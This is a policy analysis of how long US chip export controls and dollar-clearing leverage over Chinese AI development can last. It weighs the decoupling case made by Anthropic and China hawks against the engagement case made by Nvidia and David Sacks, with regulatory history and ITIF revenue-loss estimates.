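# How Long American Chip and Financial Leverage over Chinese Technology Will Last

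## What leverage the United States has and what it would mean for it to last

The United States can restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and the dollar payment system, all of which Chinese technology companies need. This gives it leverage, the ability to change what another country does or can do by controlling something it needs. Washington has used its leverage over chips since October 2022 and has changed its approach several times. Most recently, in November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before Chinese companies could rent large numbers of American chips in other countries.

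This kind of leverage is temporary because China can learn to make what the United States withholds, get it through a middleman, do without it, or retaliate so strongly that the United States stops withholding it. Americans disagree about how long the window before any of that happens will be and how to use it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, describes the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks as wanting to tighten controls while the American lead is large. Their position can be called the decoupling school. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, speaks for the engagement school, which would keep selling to China so that it continues to need American products. A third view is that AI will take decades to change economies and armies, in which case a lead of a few years is worth less than either school supposes.

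### Who controls each step in making an AI chip

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google, design most of the world's AI processors. Nvidia owns no factory that makes them. Its engineers plan where tens of billions of transistors should go, using specialised software that comes mostly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. China has caught up more in design than in any other step of chip production. Huawei has a respectable AI chip, the Ascend, and several smaller Chinese firms have their own, but Huawei has trouble getting enough Ascends made.

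Foundries are factories that print other companies' designs onto silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC prints nearly all the leading AI chips. South Korea's Samsung is a distant second, and China's best foundry, SMIC, is several years behind both. American law reaches the foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because they use American machines and software. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the Commerce Department can require a licence for a chip made abroad if American technology helped to make it. But it can be hard to tell whose chip a foundry is making, because a Chinese firm can place its order through a company with no visible tie to China. To address this, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in January 2025, which sets out the checks foundries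 and chip packagers should run on their customers.

The hardest machine to replace in a foundry is the one that prints the circuit with light. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. China has DUV machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon. A foundry can use them to draw finer lines than the light would normally allow by exposing the same layer several times with small offsets. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which reduces the number of working chips per wafer. American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) are strong in the machines for other steps, such as etching the silicon and inspecting the result.

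An AI chip also needs memory beside it that can deliver data as fast as the processor uses it. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, does this by stacking memory chips. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make practically all of it. Nvidia's H200 has essentially the same processor as the older H100, but sells as a better chip because it has 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80 and reads it about 40% faster. In 2026, HBM is the main limit on how many AI chips China can produce.

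Americans control chip design and some of the chipmaking machinery. For the rest, Washington needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate, or needs their companies to fear losing American parts and customers. A ban on chips hurts China immediately, but the effect shrinks as Chinese chips improve. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to hurt, because the machines already in Chinese factories keep running. But lithography machines are much harder to copy than chips, so the machine ban may still matter long after the chip ban has stopped mattering.

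### Why dollar payments pass through American banks

Banks settle most dollar payments between themselves on the books of the Federal Reserve or through CHIPS, a private clearing house in New York whose members are large banks with offices in the United States. A foreign bank that is not a member keeps an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank that is. When a Chinese company pays a Brazilian supplier in dollars, the company's bank tells its correspondent in New York to take the money from its account and send it to the New York bank where the supplier's bank has an account. Neither company is American, but both New York banks are under American jurisdiction and must obey American sanctions. Some dollar payments can avoid New York, because two customers of the same foreign bank can settle on that bank's own books, and Hong Kong runs a local clearing system for dollars. But a bank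 that offers these services usually also wants dollars it can spend elsewhere, so it needs an account in the United States and has reason to fear losing it.

### Denial, dependence and bargaining

A government that controls something another country needs can withhold it, sell it, or trade it for something else. People who argue about "keeping our leverage" often mean different uses, and the three stop working for different reasons.

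Denial means withholding a good to slow China down. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Denial stops working when China has enough chips anyway, whether by making them, buying whatever remains legal, smuggling them, or renting chips located in another country. China's total supply matters, so even a perfect ban on sales achieves little if smuggling or renting makes up the difference. How much is enough depends on the task. Matching the newest American model takes more computing power, or compute, nearly every year, while matching a *given* level of ability takes less every year as methods improve. Denial can therefore still hinder China from matching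 the newest model long after it has failed to keep China from reaching a given level of ability.

Dependence means selling to China so that it keeps needing American products. It ends when China stops buying, which can happen before Chinese chips are as good as American ones. Beijing can order its companies to buy Huawei's chips and put up with the inferior product for a few years. The United States can also end dependence by cutting off the supply, and a Chinese buyer who has seen that happen once will plan for the next time. Dependence brings in revenue and keeps Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software every year that it continues, but it is useful as a threat in a crisis only if an American president is willing to cut off the supply.

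Bargaining means trading access for concessions. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the restriction as a negotiating chip in that year's trade talks. Such a threat stops working when Beijing no longer fears it, or when Beijing knows that carrying it out would do the United States too much harm. One effective Chinese countermeasure may be enough to bring this about suddenly, even if the American lead in chips has not shrunk.

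These uses conflict. The United States cannot withhold a chip from China and also keep China dependent on it. It can compromise by selling an older chip and withholding the newest, which has been American policy since January 2026. Bargaining weakens the other two uses, because a concession Beijing values usually means giving up part of the control itself.

### The test

Leverage lasts long enough if it keeps working until the desired outcome is achieved.

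Suppose, to use invented numbers, that denial will work for four more years. That is long enough if the aim is to stay ahead until AI systems can do AI research without human help, and that is two years off. If the aim is to keep the Chinese armed forces from using AI well, and armies take fifteen years to absorb a new technology, four years of denial will do little more than delay them. The schools mostly argue about how long the controls will work, but much of their disagreement is about how long the controls need to work.

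How long each form of leverage lasts also depends on the others. Withholding chips gives every Chinese AI company a reason to help Huawei improve, which may shorten the time that withholding them works. Selling chips adds to what China can build in the meantime. Leverage also seldom ends on a single date. Rhodium Group compared the AI compute installed in the United States with the compute Chinese firms can access by any route. If Washington tightly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and revokes its H200 licences, the American lead in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast. If President Trump instead lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and drops to 5 or 3 times by 2030.

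So the ratio at the end of the decade is the same under strict controls if Chinese factories succeed as it is under lenient controls if they don't. The scenarios range from 17 to 5, which is too wide a spread to predict how long American leverage will last. But they suggest that what happens in Chinese factories could matter about as much as anything Congress does. Whether a lead of five to one still counts as denial depends on what China is trying to do with its share.

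There are four outcomes that American officials and analysts might reasonably want.

One goal is to slow China's frontier models, so that its best AI systems stay further behind the American ones. This goal calls for denial. How long denial must hold depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group sees the central question as whether recursive self-improvement without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or play out gradually. If it would give a decisive advantage, denial might need to hold for only a short time.

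Slowing China's military use of AI is the official reason for most of the controls, and probably the hardest outcome to get from them. The Commerce Department's November rule lists fears of better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, and disinformation. But using a model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, and an army can get priority for the chips its country has. China therefore gets enough chips for military use early, while Washington would like to hold it back for a long time.

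If the goal is to keep China dependent on American chips, as the engagement school wants, the leverage has to last indefinitely. The practical question is whether sales slow China's replacement of American chips or only fill the gap while the replacement goes ahead.

The last is an agreement on AI, such as joint limits on dangerous systems. This requires bargaining, and the threat has to outlast the negotiation, because once it expires China needs some other reason to comply.

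### How the controls have changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules. It can change them without a vote in Congress and has often done so.

- October 2022: The department required licences for sales to China of AI chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, and of the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly and so escaped the rule.
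- October 2023: The department closed that gap by judging chips mainly on their calculating power. The trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, noted that the China-wide licensing of 2022 stayed in place. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM and to more chipmaking machines. As Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts, several more rules followed in the Biden administration's last weeks. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put most of the world under a system of chip licences.
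- April to August 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April and said in July that it would license them. In August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. In between, in May, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: The department opened the way for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.
- 16 November 2026: The department released its rule on remote access. It published the rule, and the rule took effect, on 19 November.

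In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, which the same administration had judged too dangerous to sell nine months earlier. Exporters must show that sales to China will not make American customers wait longer. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

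The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the range of goods and transactions that need a licence. It is less fair as a description of how good a chip Chinese companies may lawfully buy, because the United States loosened that limit sharply in January 2026.

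### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but until November they could rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this by controlling the supply of chips rather than the renting itself. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

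Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. The largest American AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands, so this is a low threshold. Data centres that work as one over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large order among linked sites. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Those that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products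 for users.

Other parts of the rule deal with China getting chips covertly. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the customer is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller reports the sale. The department chose these five countries because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, and some chip designers now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

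Under the rule, the Commerce Department will consider applications for remote access case by case, so Chris McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, overstates it in saying that the rule "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of chips. Officials could use the same text to deny nearly every application or to grant many licences, and it is unsettled which officials will decide. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce is responsible for export controls. (The "super intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for AI in general.) The announcement came in the week of Trump's visit to China, and Hindustan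 Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

### The bills before Congress

A single department can write and rewrite the controls, and several members of Congress want to put them into law. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which carries many other measures because Congress passes it every year. Beijing objected at once, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 10 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described their inclusion as only possible. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put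 on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), and Congress was on course to pass them within days but had not yet done so. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act, as McGuire describes it, would ban the export to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of lithography that China can still buy. Of the three bills, it would put the most pressure on an ally, since ASML is Dutch. When senators introduced the third, the Chip Security Act, in 2025, its main idea was that advanced chips should be able to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to spot.

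The Remote Access Security Act, which is not one of the three, passed the House on its own in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled chips, whereas the November rule can restrict that access only by controlling how the hardware is sold and moved. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's legal claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and a statute would give future controls a stronger legal basis.

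The AI Overwatch Act matters most for the two clocks. McGuire, who wants denial, favours it because it would prevent "future backsliding", but people who want an agreement with China would see that backsliding as the concession needed to get one. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips to Beijing before the middle of 2028.

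## The case for tightening chip controls while the lead is large

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sets out the argument behind bills like these. It argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to match American ones but too little compute. China cannot make up the shortage with its own chips for years, because it cannot buy EUV machines and makes too little HBM. It has kept up by smuggling American chips, by renting them abroad, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the country with more compute will pull further ahead. If Washington shuts off the smuggling, renting and distillation now, the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

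In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China doesn't match the models American companies release that year until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set the rules for AI. In its bad scenario, Washington has left gaps in its chip controls open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by adopting them faster in China and selling them cheaply abroad. Chinese firms can also export data centres built on older chips, because American chips help meet demand in China.

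In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", but it did not show how it calculated that the lead would grow to 12 to 24 months. Suppose the lead was six months, so that Chinese laboratories had just reached the American level of November 2025. For the lead to grow to 12 months by the end of 2028, they would have to cover 25 months of American progress in 31 months, or about four-fifths of the American pace. For it to grow to 24 months, they would have to cover only 13 months of American progress, or about two-fifths of the pace. A 12-month lead would therefore require a modest Chinese slowdown, while a 24-month lead is hard to imagine unless being ahead helps American laboratories pull further ahead.

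### Why compute would hold Chinese laboratories back

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Washington can limit China's access to chips, but it can do little about the country's engineers, data or cheap electricity.

Chinese executives have described the same shortage. Greg Allen's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption "in the short term". This is fairly good evidence, since a Chinese executive who wants the bans lifted has little reason to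 say publicly that they work. But the statements are old by the standards of AI, and Wang was talking only about the short term.

A national chip shortage need not leave a country's best laboratory short of chips. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. That five-to-one ratio is close to the six to one at which Rhodium Group's scenarios start. Yet the AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind, partly because American chips are divided among companies. If Beijing gathered two-thirds of China's chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's AI compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The American advantage in building the best model would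 then be at most two to one in compute.

This part of the case would be refuted if a Chinese laboratory matched the newest American models with far fewer chips and without copying from them. If a laboratory matched them by pooling the country's chips, the claim about compute would still hold, but the national ratio would be a poor guide to the lead.

### Why China could not make the chips in time

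Allen recounts that in mid-2019 Huawei launched an AI chip that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet demand. SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years.

Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of advanced chips by itself in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre. If Washington enforced the rules strictly and extended them to key equipment and components, it thought this might happen in the late 2030s.

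The AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself very rapidly in 2027 or 2028, before Chinese factories could catch up. It conceded that China will be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s. The case for tightening controls could therefore fail if Chinese factories catch up sooner than expected or AI progresses more slowly.

### Why a lead would grow

Researchers improve AI by running experiments, which require chips. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and the improvements it finds let it do more with the same chips. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI systems take over the research. At that point, chips for testing ideas are scarcer than good researchers, because a laboratory can run more copies of its model. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI multiplied the supply of top-quality researchers by 1,000 while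 compute stayed the same, and progress sped up only 25 times. On that scale, China would gain little even if it had two to four times as much human talent as the United States.

Dario Amodei wrote in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can observe this firsthand.

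But the lead may not compound. The AI Futures Project itself calls algorithmic secrets "leaky", because researchers change employers and anyone can learn a lot from published papers or from talking to a model. If American methods reach China within months, faster American research speeds up Chinese research too. The lead might then stay at six months indefinitely, although six months would matter more when AI is improving faster. If Washington tightens the controls, AI does a growing share of the research, and Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, then either leads don't compound or too much knowledge leaks for compounding to matter.

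### What the conclusion still needs

All this shows at most that keeping chips from China would keep America ahead for longer. The case for tightening controls now depends on two more claims.

One claim behind this case is that Washington can close the gaps in its chip controls. Anthropic treats this as a matter of better rules and larger enforcement budgets. In 2025 the AI Futures Project thought a few hundred million dollars would be enough, when the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $200 million. The project reached its figure by rounding up generously from the $57 million recommended by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. That is a weak basis for an estimate, and nobody had tested it. The November rule on remote access now gives Washington a way to act on one of the gaps Anthropic named in May. If Chinese companies' use of American chips keeps growing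 anyway, the claim will be hard to defend.

The other is that a year or two is worth having. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains that the case against China came to depend on "unspecified advantages" from reaching human-level AI first. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. He thinks a lead matters only when it lets one side do something that the other cannot counter. Anthropic has an example in its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have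 used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had patched those bugs.

A head start of months is plainly useful there. It is less clear that the example carries over to armies and economies, where Anthropic expects new abilities to reach the field in "weeks, not years" but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects them to spread far more slowly.

The case for tighter controls could still hold if some of these claims are wrong. If leads do not compound, tighter controls might still keep the gap at about a year. But if Washington cannot stop the leaks, or China makes enough chips by 2028, the United States cannot secure a long lead. And if a year's lead is worth little, there is little reason to tighten controls even if the other claims are true.

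### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei also wants a long lead so that part of it can be used to make AI safer. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of that on safety. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that companies used the time to learn how to make models behave as intended. But as Bauschard recounts, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he argues, China will go ahead, take the same risks with less care, and may be able to dominate democracies militarily.

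Amodei (2026) keeps that condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He asks Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to worries about China is that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

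So Amodei does not think America must wait for new controls before it starts to slow down. The steps so far are small. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model and a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. A lead of several months is long enough for delays like these, but a slowdown of a year or two would require either a much longer lead or a China that was slowing down as well.

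The difficulty with this sum is that America cannot use the same month of lead for safety and also keep it as a military advantage. If American companies use all of a 12-month lead for testing, they reach the dangerous stage at the same time as China. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". That can be true only if China loses about as much time as America gives up. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view of the plan, and would be right if China lost no time.

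### What the lead is for

People who agree on tighter controls want them for different reasons, and some of the reasons conflict.

McGuire is mainly concerned with whether the controls actually deny chips to China. He thinks the most important task after Huang's testimony to Congress is to find out how many Nvidia chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies. He considers it risky to leave enforcement to private companies, and he points to a gap in the rules that Nvidia could not close however diligent it was. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, can buy AI chips without a licence because the rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. The case for closing that gap does not depend on any particular view of recursive self-improvement.

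Derek Scissors and Wong (2026) put more of the blame on the government in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. They wrote during the Nvidia scandal, which led Congress to consider legislation restricting chip sales (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). They argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". If they are right, a larger enforcement budget will not be enough, because the same administration would be spending it.

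Others see the lead as a means to an agreement. Anthropic says that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would ever sign a deal that left it permanently in second place. They propose threatening to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat works only if Washington is prepared not to carry it out once China agrees.

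Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should instead pause AI research first to show Beijing that it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks fail. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead. The same group wrote in 2025 that chip enforcement should be the American government's first priority if it meant to race, so the group's support for the controls has always been conditional.

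Beijing's first response does not support the view that an American lead brings China to negotiate. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the September essay as proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. But governments often use such language before negotiating, and in the same month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation was possible with the controls in place. Bauschard raises the worse possibility that Chinese leaders who saw an overwhelming American lead coming might act against Taiwan before that lead became permanent.

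### Anthropic's interest in the policy

Anthropic would profit from the outcome it recommends. In its good scenario, Chinese AI firms "do not compete for global market share" outside a narrow group of autocracies. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, counts frontier laboratories "seeking protection from competition" among those pressing for tighter controls. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, so it probably gains when those Nvidia cannot sell in China become available to other buyers.

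Anthropic's interest in this conclusion does not make the argument false, and Nvidia has at least as large an interest in the opposite one. Much of the case also has support from people who would not profit from it, including Liang, who wanted the chips that the controls kept from him, and the AI Futures Project, which would most like a treaty that restrained Anthropic along with everyone else.

Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to doubt the claims that rest on its word. Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy, and readers can fairly suspect Anthropic of the same. Outsiders can check Huawei's output and the gap between Chinese and American models. They have much less evidence for judging the figure of 12 to 24 months, or Amodei's remark at Davos in January that selling such chips to China was "a bit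 like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

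## The case for selling chips and keeping China dependent on them

Jensen Huang has called comparisons like this "lunacy". In April 2026, while still Nvidia's chief executive, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a chip is not enriched uranium and that China can make chips itself. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November, holding about 3.61% of the company. Rhodium Group recounts that the board asked him to resign after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. That is a reason to doubt Huang's word on where Nvidia's chips went, but it has little bearing on his argument, which other people share.

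David Sacks made much the same argument as the White House's "AI czar", a job he had left by June 2026. Neither man would sell China everything. Sacks opposed selling the best chips, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025), and Huang wanted American laboratories to get Nvidia's newest chips first. They make three arguments that are easy to confuse, though any one could be true without the others: sales keep Chinese programmers on American technology, the revenue pays for American research, and trade makes conflict less likely.

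### Keeping Chinese programmers on Nvidia

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software and a large stock of ready-made code that goes with it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang described a loop in which having more chips in use attracts more developers, who write better programs for those chips, which increases sales. By his count, half the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei will benefit from the same loop.

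Huang also worries that customers in other countries might turn to Huawei. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. If those models ran best on Huawei's chips, a customer in India or the Middle East would have a reason to buy those chips. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first.

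Sacks made the government's case to the radio host Hugh Hewitt in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), shortly after Trump decided to allow sales of the H200. He called the H200 a "lagging" chip and argued that selling it would take revenue from Huawei and keep several hundred thousand Chinese developers on CUDA. He saw value in "maintaining a Chinese dependency" on older American chips. If Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, he thought, it would grow large enough to export cheap chips worldwide.

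Patel and Huang disagreed about how hard it is to leave CUDA. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese rivals. Huang replied that a driver can change car brands overnight, whereas moving to another computing platform takes so much work that most people never do it. Both may be right, because moving takes engineers' time, which a leading laboratory can spare and a small company often can't. So CUDA is probably harder to leave for China's ordinary developers than for DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models worry Washington most.

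Estimates of how long China will stay dependent are little better than guesses. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200 thought Chinese companies would switch within "days or weeks" once Huawei's chips caught up. In *Escape Velocity* (2026), the industry analysts at Futurum expect China to stop depending on CUDA by 2028 for running models and by 2030 for training them, but they don't measure the cost of switching.

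Sacks's claim about Huawei's revenue is also weaker if Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand it already has, as IFP, an American think tank, argues. In that case, an Nvidia chip sold in China adds to China's total and at most lowers the prices Huawei can charge. Huang disagreed, telling Patel that Huawei was shipping "millions" of chips and that China had plenty of compute. If so, China has less to fear from losing Nvidia. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to keep China as a customer if China would do the same things without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia, but not why doing without it would hurt them much.

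### Paying for American research

Huang told an audience in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). He had estimated the cost of that spring's H20 ban at $5.5 billion in written-off inventory, $15 billion in lost sales and perhaps $3 billion in lost taxes, and he valued the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concludes more generally that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips.

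ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, from November 2025, estimates the damage from losing chip sales to China. American companies sold about $77 billion of chips there in 2024, out of $318 billion worldwide. The report considers the loss of all their China sales, half, a quarter, or the 10% that might be lost if Washington only blacklisted particular Chinese companies. In the first year, losing all of the sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion and eliminate more than 80,000 jobs in the chip industry and almost 500,000 in the rest of the economy. The annual losses would then grow.

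| Chinese revenue lost | Years after the cut | Revenue lost | Research spending lost | Chip-industry jobs lost | Other jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | $83.6bn | $15.3bn | 99,000 | 564,000 |
| All | 10 | $91.1bn | $16.6bn | 117,000 | 669,000 |
| Half | 5 | $41.8bn | $7.6bn | 49,000 | 282,000 |
| Half | 10 | $45.5bn | $8.3bn | 59,000 | 335,000 |
| A quarter | 5 | $20.9bn | $3.8bn | 25,000 | 141,000 |
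| A quarter | 10 | $22.8bn | $4.2bn | 29,000 | 167,000 |
| 10% (blacklist) | 5 | $8.4bn | $1.5bn | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| 10% (blacklist) | 10 | $9.1bn | $1.7bn | 12,000 | 67,000 |

ITIF assumes that companies always spend about 18% of revenue on research, that jobs fall in proportion to revenue, and that each chip job supports 5.7 others. It also assumes that rivals in other countries take over all the lost sales, in proportion to their present shares of each kind of chip, and that sales to China would otherwise have kept growing at their 2020–2024 rate of under 2% a year. The research assumption is cautious, since a company that loses revenue may also reduce the share it spends on research.

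But the model covers every kind of chip, including memory and the sensors in cars, and ITIF says actual controls are much narrower than a full cut-off. The model also assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, which actually stops foreign factories from filling much of the gap in AI chips. Even in the worst case, research spending drops from $56 billion in 2024 to about $43 billion but is back to about $57 billion after five years. After ten years it reaches $78 billion, instead of the $95 billion it would otherwise have reached.

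ITIF's model can't settle whether the market would go to Huawei. It shows Chinese companies picking up only $9 billion of the $77 billion in sales lost in the first year, and South Korean companies more than twice as much, but that is because it divides the lost sales in proportion to current market share.

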